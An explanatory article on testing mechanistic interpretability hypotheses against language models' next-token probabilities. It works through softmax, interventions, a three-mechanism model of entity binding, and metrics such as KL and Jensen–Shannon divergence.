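# Testing mechanistic explanations of language models against their token probabilities

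## What does it mean for an explanation to predict token probabilities?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network that matter to some behaviour and propose an explanation of what those parts do. Some of these explanations looked convincing at first and later proved false. Researchers can test explanations of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fairly directly. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word, so a correct explanation of how it works should imply something about those probabilities. Anyone with access to the model can compare the implied probabilities with the real ones.

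*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding how networks make decisions. It defines this understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network better.

### From text to probabilities

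A language model works with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In their example of a prediction, the model is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The next-token distribution is the complete list of such probabilities, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

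The model does not compute probabilities straight away. It first computes a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens:

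| Token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Pete | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| pie | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every entry in the third column by the same amount. A gap of 1 always makes one token 2.72 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 2 makes it 7.39 times as probable. For this reason, many studies track the logit difference, which is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and an incorrect one. Another advantage of this measure, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)*, is that a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

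The formula often includes a temperature, which divides every logit before the exponential. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) write it this way in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. At a temperature of 2, the logits above become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and Ann's probability falls to 0.63, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

### What is inside the model

Most large language models are transformers. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes them roughly as follows. Each token in the input gets a vector, or list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

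Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. At each position, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of their information to the current token's stream. At the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road". A layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

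An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which Jurafsky and Martin call a "feedforward layer", works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. It can use information from other tokens only if attention heads have already moved that information to the position.

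After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models (2024)* presents the computation as a series of vector additions, followed by this matrix and the softmax. Because of these additions, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head added to the logit for "Ann" and how much it added to the logit for "Pete". This calculation covers only the head's direct effect. The head also changes the input to every later layer, and to measure that indirect effect, a researcher has to intervene in the model and run it.

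### Circuits, explanations and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, it might consist of five attention heads, one MLP layer and the connections between them. A mechanistic explanation adds to the circuit an algorithm and a claim about which components carry out each step.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that the algorithm be "runnable", meaning detailed enough to turn into a working program, and "locatable", meaning that its stages match the model's layers. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction among what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. Researchers can inspect every weight and multiplication in a neural network, so they know its implementation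 but still have to find the algorithm.

Sharkey and colleagues divide all reverse engineering, including that of neural networks, into three steps. In decomposition, researchers break the network into simpler parts. In description, they propose what each part does and how the parts interact. In validation, they test this hypothesis by checking whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. If it fails, they decompose the network differently or improve the description. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often stopped after description and treated a hypothesis as a conclusion.

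Much of the evidence for both description and validation comes from two kinds of intervention. One is ablation, which removes the information a component carries by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input). If the model's output changes, the component mattered to that output. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* names zero and the component's mean activation as the two standard replacements. Researchers also commonly use the component's activation on another input.

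An interchange intervention is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the copied activations carried information that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment cannot detect information that the two runs share, such as that the answer is a city.

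Neither tool shows what algorithm the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If ablating a component ruins the output, the component is causally relevant, but several accounts of what it does may fit that result. The size of the damage is also a poor guide to the component's contribution, because later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input.

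### Three tests that are easy to confuse

A paper that reports a validated explanation may have done any of three different things. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a study of how models link names to objects, uses the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Suppose a model gives "Ann" a probability of 0.80, "Pete" 0.15 and "pie" 0.05. Suppose also that we hypothesize that the model works out which clause mentions pie, stores that clause's number at the last token, and then uses the number to fetch the name from that clause.

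A researcher can run the circuit by itself. They keep the heads and MLP layers that supposedly do this job, ablate everything else, feed in the question and read off the distribution. If "Ann" still gets about 0.80 and "Pete" about 0.15, the circuit has high faithfulness, meaning it closely reproduces the output of the intact model.

The model's own weights produced those results without using the hypothesis about clause numbers, and they would have produced the same results if the heads were doing something else entirely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* used mean ablation to check that its small circuits were faithful, and treated working out what each circuit did as a separate job that took roughly a day per circuit. *CircuitKIT (2026)* reports that, for the well-studied task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, one search algorithm found a circuit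 with a perfect ablation score that shared no attention heads with the published circuit.

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's components, a change that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms? (2026)* calls context distortion. A faithful circuit therefore matches the intact model while running under conditions that never occur in the intact model.

Another option is to calculate probabilities from the written hypothesis without intervening inside the model. The clause-number explanation needs some added assumptions to make this possible. Suppose the name in the chosen clause gets a logit of 3, the name in the neighbouring clause gets 1 because the stored number is slightly blurred, and a word that is not a name gets 0. Softmax turns these into the predicted distribution of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, as in the table above. The researcher has this prediction before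 running the model on the question. It is close to the intact model's 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, although the probability for "Pete" is somewhat too low.

Correct predictions are evidence for the algorithm, since the algorithm produced them, but they are little evidence of where in the model it runs. A rival algorithm can often predict the probabilities just as well. If the model ignores clause numbers and looks up whichever name goes with "pie", for example, that hypothesis gives the same three probabilities with suitable strengths. Agreement on a single question is particularly weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs (2026)* makes the same point about circuits, where a match on one sample is very little evidence that the underlying algorithms are alike. Testing on new inputs is more demanding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational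 Explanation*, argue that an algorithm is a good guide to unobserved behaviour only if the system handles an open-ended range of inputs by the same template, and they worry about internal variables that exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find them.

The researcher can separate the two hypotheses with an intervention for which they imply different answers. It uses a second input with the clauses swapped: "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?" Both hypotheses imply the right answer, "Ann", for both inputs. The researcher copies the activation at the last token from the swapped run into the original run, at a layer where the model has supposedly stored the clause number but not yet fetched the name. If the activation holds a clause number, that number is 1, because pie is in clause 1 of the swapped text. The original run then fetches the name from its own clause 1, and the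 answer becomes "Pete", with predicted probabilities of 0.844 for "Pete", 0.114 for "Ann" and 0.042 for "pie". If the activation holds a reference to pie, the answer stays "Ann".

Hu and colleagues ask for this sort of experiment when they tell researchers to state the operation a component performs and derive what follows: where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. It is also the only one of the three that tests the algorithm and its location together. But as with ablation, the model is no longer running normally, so a surprising result may come from the disturbance rather than from a mistake in the hypothesis. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine approaches by comparing a full predicted distribution with the model's distribution under intervention.

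Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. Running a circuit alone and predicting the intact model's probabilities both test only outputs, so testing the intermediate steps requires evidence from the model's internals.

### Why use probabilities at all?

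Checking only whether an explanation predicts the model's top answer is simpler than checking token probabilities, but it is a weaker test. If the text contains two names, a random guess between them will match the model's answer about half the time. Worse, if the model is good at the task, the claim that it always answers correctly will match nearly every top answer, even though it describes no mechanism.

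An explanation's predictions should be compared with the model's own token probabilities, not with the correct answers, so a good explanation also predicts the model's mistakes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need (2024)* makes a similar distinction in evaluating compressed models. Accuracy measures how capable a model is. To find how far a compressed model has drifted from the original, the paper uses distance measures that compare the two models' outputs.

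Two hypotheses can predict the same top answer but imply different mechanisms. Suppose both give "Ann" a probability of 0.84, but one gives most of the remainder to "Pete" and the other gives it to "pie". The first implies that the model sometimes mixes up the people, and the second that it sometimes repeats the last thing mentioned. A test that compared only the top answers would score them equally. The probability of the top answer matters too, since a hypothesis that gives "Ann" 0.51 describes a model that is wrong almost half the time, while one that gives her 0.99 describes a model that is hardly ever wrong. Predicted mistakes can also be checked, even if the wrong answer is never the most likely one. For example, a probability of 0.114 for "Pete" implies that about one sampled answer in nine will be "Pete". In compressed models, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language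 Models (2026)* found that compression shifts the probabilities of other tokens as well as the top two.

The idea that a model's probabilities for wrong answers are informative is older than today's language models. Hinton and colleagues observed that an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that this chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. They argued that such ratios reveal how the network generalizes. To support this, they trained a small network to match a large network's probabilities on images of handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the small network's training images. Once they had raised a single bias term to suit the test data, the small network correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for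 images of other digits.

Hinton and colleagues also warned that training hardly constrains the very negative logits. These may be mostly noise, so an explanation that gets a one-in-a-billion probability wrong may not have missed anything real. The larger practical problem is that a hypothesis can be too vague to predict a probability. "The model fetches the name from the clause with the stored number", as worded, gives no probability for "Pete". The 3 and the 1 in the example were added to the hypothesis, and different numbers would have given a different prediction from the same sentence.

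## How is a hypothesis turned into a predicted distribution?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues got numbers like the 3 and the 1 for Ann and Pete from data instead of inventing them. They wrote a formula with adjustable weights, fitted the weights to a model's behaviour under interchange interventions, and checked the formula on combinations they had left out of the fit.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger give models lists of clauses, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", followed by a question such as "What does Ann love?" To answer it, a model must have linked Ann to ale, which researchers call binding. The prevailing view was the clause-number hypothesis, that models find the answer by its position. In the slides of their conference talk, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, they point out that a key experiment behind this view covered two models and one task, always with two clauses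 and a question about the last item in a clause. When they added clauses, accuracy stayed above 98% but the models relied less on position, so the models must also have been using something else.

### Three mechanisms

A model could use any of three mechanisms to answer the question in the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The positional mechanism stores the number 4 and fetches the food from clause 4. The lexical mechanism stores the name "Tim" and fetches the food from whichever clause contains that name. The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, which leads to the word "tea" wherever it appears in the text.

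The reflexive mechanism is useful, even though a model that can point to the answer seems to have found it already, because attention only runs backwards. Suppose the text says that Tim loves tea, and the question is "Who loves tea?" When the model processes "Tim", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so nothing stored at "Tim" can record what Tim loves, and a search for the name marked "tea" would fail. But the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the later word "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it to the name.

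Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came first in its clause, accuracy fell to 6% after they stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier appearance and the token just after it. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even after they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed items. This fits the idea that a model must fetch a reflexive pointer from the earlier text, while the question alone supplies what the lexical mechanism needs.

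### Inputs on which the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary question, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second, counterfactual text for each original: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They then copied the last token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run. The new answer depends on what the copied activation holds:

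| Content of the copied activation | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|
| The clause number, 2 | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

They copied at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. This layer differed between models but stayed the same across tasks.

An answer of "pie" is still ambiguous, because "pie" is also the right answer to the counterfactual question. The copied activation might have held the finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual text so that Ann loves cod, a word that isn't in the original text. The model would then output "cod" if the activation held the finished answer, but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to. The model did not output "cod" when the activation was copied at the chosen layer. It did when the activation was copied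 one layer later, which rules out the possibility that the model never outputs words missing from its text.

The main experiments used 20 clauses. In the first and last clauses, the clause number almost entirely determined the answer, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Those that matched none of the three clustered around the clause with the copied number. When the researchers averaged the logits over many runs, the positional effect was a broad bump across neighbouring clauses, while the lexical and reflexive effects were sharp spikes on single clauses.

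### Combining several algorithms

If no single mechanism explains the answers, a researcher needs a way to combine several. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took this idea from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025). A causal model here is an algorithm written as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one, so a researcher can change one variable and work out what the output should become.

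Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with the last two. In the middle layers, each of these algorithms correctly predicted the results of only some interchange interventions. A success rate of 70%, for example, is hard to interpret because the algorithm could be mostly right, or it could be a misleading description that happens to work often.

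Their solution is to assign each input to a single algorithm. They illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. If the first number is at most 3, the network adds the first two numbers first. If the first number is between 4 and 6, the network adds the last two first. Otherwise, it adds all three at once. For each input, only the assigned algorithm's variables are active.

One of the available algorithms, "add all three at once", is trivial because it specifies no intermediate steps, yet it predicted the result of every intervention correctly. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both how often the predictions hold under intervention (which they call faithfulness, a different use of the word from the one for circuits) and what share of inputs is assigned a nontrivial algorithm. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, they required every prediction to hold. In the examples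 they describe, single algorithms covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. However, their procedure assigns inputs to algorithms based on which interventions succeeded, rather than on a reason why the network should treat those inputs differently.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the scheme by letting all three mechanisms act on every input and adding their effects, rather than assigning each input to one mechanism. The sum gives every candidate a logit and therefore a probability, whereas an algorithm that outputs "jam" gives only a yes-or-no prediction.

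### The formula

Let $n$ be the number of clauses, and let $i$ be the clause that contains a candidate answer. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. In the Ann and Tim example these are 2, 1 and 3. The candidate in clause $i$ gets the logit

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

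The positional term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on clause $i_P$. The other two terms are "one-hot": $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ equals 1 for the clause that the lexical mechanism picks out and 0 for every other clause, so the lexical mechanism raises one candidate and leaves the rest alone. The width of the bell curve depends on the clause:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

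This lets the curve be narrow for early and late clauses and wide for the middle ones. Because a Gaussian always has the same total area, a wider curve is also lower, so a single weight $w_{\text{pos}}$ can produce both the blurring and the weakening in the middle.

The data determine $w_{\text{pos}}$, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, and one lexical and one reflexive weight for each clause. With 20 clauses, that makes 44 fitted numbers. The hypothesis specifies the rest, including the shapes of the three terms, the rule that they add, and the clause each mechanism selects.

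In an invented example with the four clauses from before, the positional bump adds 1, 2, 1 and 0 to the four candidates, the lexical weight for clause 1 is 2, and the reflexive weight for clause 3 is 3.

| Candidate | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 |
| jam | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.09 |
| pie | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.66 |
| tea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

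With the positional term alone, "jam" would have the highest probability, 0.53. The other two terms leave its logit at 2 but raise the logits of its competitors, so its probability drops to 0.09. The positional term also raises the logit of "pie" a little, because clause 3 is next to clause 2.

In the averaged logits, the lexical spike grew when it was close to the positional clause and shrank when it was close to the reflexive one. The formula can't reproduce this because it adds separate terms, and its lexical weight depends only on $i_L$.

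### Fitting and testing it

The main fit used gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and a task about a music festival. Each clause names a performer, a type of music and an instrument, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The question gives two of these and asks for the third.

Each of the three indices can take any value from 1 to 20, which gives 8,000 combinations. For every combination, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions, or 1.2 million in total. In each run, they applied softmax to the logits of only the 20 candidates. They then averaged the 150 results into one distribution per combination. They used 70% of the 8,000 averaged distributions to fit the weights, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test.

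To measure the match, they used Jensen–Shannon similarity, which runs from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. It equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the distance that the fitting procedure tried to minimize. The test scores depended on which item the question asked for:

| Hypothesis | Performer (first) | Music (middle) | Instrument (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
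| Oracle | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| One-hot positional term | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Prevailing positional view | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
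| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The oracle replaces the bell curve with the positional logits measured in the model, so it shows how much a better curve could add. The improvement is very small on this scale. The gap looks larger when measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. In one direction of that divergence, the full formula scores 0.22, 0.17 and 0.26 for the three questions, and the oracle scores 0.14, 0.08 and 0.14.

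The best evidence for the mechanisms is how the scores change with the question. If the answer comes first in its clause, only the reflexive mechanism should matter, because attention can't use later tokens. Removing the reflexive term lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowers it by only 0.01. If the answer comes last, the pattern reverses. If it comes in the middle, one of the question's two clues comes before it and the other after, and both terms contribute. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern from a flexible curve with no real mechanism behind it.

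The comparison with the prevailing view makes the new mechanisms look more important than they are. That view averages 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues represented it as a distribution that puts all its probability on one clause. Such a distribution scores very low whenever the model spreads its probability over several clauses. Someone who believed in the positional mechanism could accept that the clause number is stored imprecisely. The version with only the bell curve averages about 0.76, so more than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from blurring the old mechanism, without adding a new one.

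In the table's ablations, the formula with only the lexical term scores 0.12 when the question asks for the performer, far below a uniform guess. Refitting the weights for that version could have set them all to zero and matched the uniform guess exactly, so 0.12 can't be the best score for a purely lexical hypothesis. If the researchers computed the other ablations in the same way, those scores show how much the full formula depends on each term, but they understate how well rival hypotheses without that term could do.

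### What "95% agreement" means

The paper's abstract reports 95% agreement with the model's next-token distributions. This figure is the average similarity score, not the percentage of cases in which the formula gives the model's answer. On the same scale, a uniform guess has "50% agreement", although it would pick the model's most probable token out of 20 candidates only 5% of the time.

A hypothesis can score high without identifying the model's most probable token. If the model gives "jam" a probability of 0.6 and "pie" 0.4, and the hypothesis gives "jam" 0.4 and "pie" 0.6, their similarity is 0.97. A hypothesis can also identify the most probable token and still score badly. If the model gives "jam" 0.51 and "pie" 0.49, a hypothesis that gives "jam" a probability of 1 scores only 0.70.

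The score covers only the 20 listed candidates, and the formula makes no prediction about the rest of the vocabulary. Before the comparison, the researchers rescaled the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, so the result would be the same whether the model gave them 99% of its total probability or 10%.

Averaging also hides differences between prompts. If, for some combination, the model answers "ale" with near certainty on half the prompts and "pie" with near certainty on the other half, the averaged distribution gives each about 0.5. A formula that predicts 0.5 for each would then get an almost perfect score while being badly wrong about every prompt. This matters for the hypothesis because Gur-Arieh and colleagues suppose that the mechanisms add up within each run. A model that switched from one mechanism to another between prompts, more as Pîslar and colleagues describe, could produce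 the same averages.

All of these distributions also come from a model under intervention. In an ordinary run, the three mechanisms pick out the same clause. If that is clause 3, the invented weights from the example give "pie" a logit of 7 and a probability of about 0.99, which is consistent with the model's high accuracy. The 0.95, however, applies to a model in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

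The formula is tested on new combinations of indices, but they come from the same task, model and 20-clause format as the 5,600 combinations used to fit it. Each lexical weight appears in about 280 of those. The test can therefore show that a weight learned in some combinations still works in others, which checks the claim that the effects add. It can't show how the formula would do with a 21st clause, because the formula has no lexical or reflexive weight for one. The researchers also chose the bell curve and the spikes after looking at averaged logits from the same kind of intervention, so the shapes, unlike the test combinations, are not independent of the data.

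Fits to other data help with that last worry. With new weights, the same formula scored 0.93 to 0.95 on a task about sports events. For qwen2.5-7b-it, a model from Alibaba, it scored 0.92 to 0.95 on both tasks. The published similarity scores cover two models and two tasks. The figures of nine models and ten tasks in the slides and the paper refer to the general pattern of positional answers at the ends and lexical or reflexive answers in the middle.

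### Longer texts and other kinds of binding

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their lists of 20 nearly identical clauses somewhat more like real documents by placing filler sentences between the clauses. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing in them to bind, such as "this is a known fact". They inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between consecutive clauses, for a total of about 10,000.

The balance of mechanisms barely changed when the text became ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one took over some of its share but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the clause number carried almost no information for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

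They present this as evidence that their model generalizes. It supports that claim for the three mechanisms but is weaker evidence for the fitted formula, because the filler results measure how often each mechanism determined the answer, not how closely the formula predicted the probabilities. The strengths of the mechanisms changed as the text grew, so weights fitted to short lists should become less accurate. In a separate experiment that padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list, the number of clauses mattered more than the length of the text.

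The problem is harder when a text gives two facts of the same kind about one person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, use texts such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by a similar sentence about Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The number of Jose's clause doesn't determine whether the answer is Austin or Berlin. Dai and colleagues argue that models store two numbers for each city, one for the person and one for the relation, like the row and column of a table. When they moved a city's activation around the plane of these two numbers, the city's logit was highest when the activation was in the city's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from it.

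They criticize earlier accounts, including the three-mechanism one, for treating binding as one-dimensional and for relying mostly on very short texts. The complaint about length is unfair to a study with 20 clauses and 10,000 tokens of text. But they are right about dimensions, because the formula has no index for the relation, so it cannot favour Berlin over Austin.

The formula also doesn't identify which attention heads perform the computation. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for binding information inside individual heads of Llama and Qwen models. Their method splits the score behind each attention weight into contributions from recognizable features and an unexplained remainder.

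*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) applies the same method to pronoun choice. Its texts introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer who is "she", and then leave a blank where the technician's pronoun belongs. A model might retrieve the pronoun bound to the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she"), or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he"). As before, each mechanism adds to the logit of one candidate. With only three pronouns, the formula has seven weights. The paper restricts the comparison to these pronouns because other words, such as "the", can be more probable than any of them.

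Across ten models, the full formula had a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.915 to 0.995. Trinley and colleagues describe this as accounting for 91–99.5% of model behaviour, which again treats a similarity score as a share. They acknowledge that some other single mechanism might fit equally well. In one of their models, OLMo-2 13B, removing the term for the technician's own pronoun raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975, and they conclude that this mechanism can add noise. But the full formula could have given that term a weight of zero, so the result may equally be due to overfitting or an incomplete fit. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the three mechanisms together score 0.991, and each alone scores at least 0.980.

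## How is the match measured, and against what?

To judge whether the gap between 0.980 and 0.991 in the pronoun study shows that the extra mechanisms matter, a reader needs to know what the measure is sensitive to, what a trivial hypothesis would have scored, and how freely the researchers could adjust the formula.

Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Hypothesis A predicts 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which picks out the model's most probable token but gives it far too much probability. Hypothesis B predicts 0.38, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.05. These are all close to the model's probabilities, but the top two tokens are in the wrong order. A uniform guess gives each token 0.25.

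| Measure | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Uniform guess | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Logit difference, first two tokens | 2.89 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Probability difference, first two tokens | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |
| KL divergence, model to hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 |
| KL divergence, hypothesis to model | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0 |
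| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 | undefined | 1 |
| R² | −1.07 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

Top-1 agreement favours A, correlation can't tell A from B, and everything else favours B.

### What each measure picks up

In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the hypothesis's.

Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which the model and the hypothesis have the same most probable token. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, gives a version for a single prompt that allows for ties:

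$$\text{top-1} = \frac{|T_p \cap T_q|}{|T_p \cup T_q|}$$

Here $T_p$ is the set of tokens that share the model's highest probability, and $T_q$ is the corresponding set for the hypothesis. The uniform guess ties all four tokens, and one of them is the model's top token, so it scores a quarter. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on which token has the highest probability, even if its lead is slight. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* points out that a small change near the boundary can flip the answer, while a larger change elsewhere may not affect it. B fails because of a shift of 0.12, while A passes despite an error of 0.40.

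The logit difference between two chosen tokens equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The model makes the first token 1.67 times as probable as the second, which is a logit difference of 0.51. Hypothesis A makes it 18 times as probable. The other tokens don't affect this measure, so a prediction of 0.05, 0.03, 0.90 and 0.02 has exactly the right logit difference but puts 90% of the probability on a token to which the model gives 15%. The probability difference, $p_a - p_b$, would show the error, because it is 0.02 for this prediction and 0.20 for the model. But a prediction of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 also has a difference of 0.20, even though it rules out two tokens that the model sometimes produces.

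Total variation distance uses every token:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 to 1. For A, 0.40 would have to move from the first token to the others. The distance does not depend on the ratios between probabilities. Predicting 0.49 for a token whose probability is 0.50 adds as much to the distance as predicting 0 for a token whose probability is 0.01, although the second prediction rules out a token that the model produces once in a hundred times.

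Ratios are what the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures. From the model to the hypothesis, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence compares the probability the model gives a token with the probability the hypothesis gives it. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, over tokens drawn from the model, and is measured in nats. A's 0.53 nats correspond to a typical ratio of 1.7, and B's 0.04 nats to 1.04. If a hypothesis gives a probability of 0 to any token the model might produce, the divergence is infinite, however good the rest of the prediction is.

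Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the divergence, and sometimes changes which hypothesis fits better. Suppose the model gives "Ann" and "Pete" 0.49 each and "pie" 0.02. A narrow hypothesis gives "Ann" 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each, and a vague one gives each word a third. The divergence from the model to the hypothesis is 1.24 for the narrow hypothesis and 0.32 for the vague one, because the narrow one nearly rules out "Pete". In the other direction, the narrow hypothesis has the lower divergence, 0.58 against 0.68, because the vague one puts a third of its probability on "pie", which the model considers unlikely.

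The direction from hypothesis to model is also more sensitive to the noise in very negative logits that Hinton and colleagues warned about. If a hypothesis gives a token a probability of 0.01, that token adds 0.09 nats to the divergence when the model's probability is one in a million, and 0.16 when it is one in a billion.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

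$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

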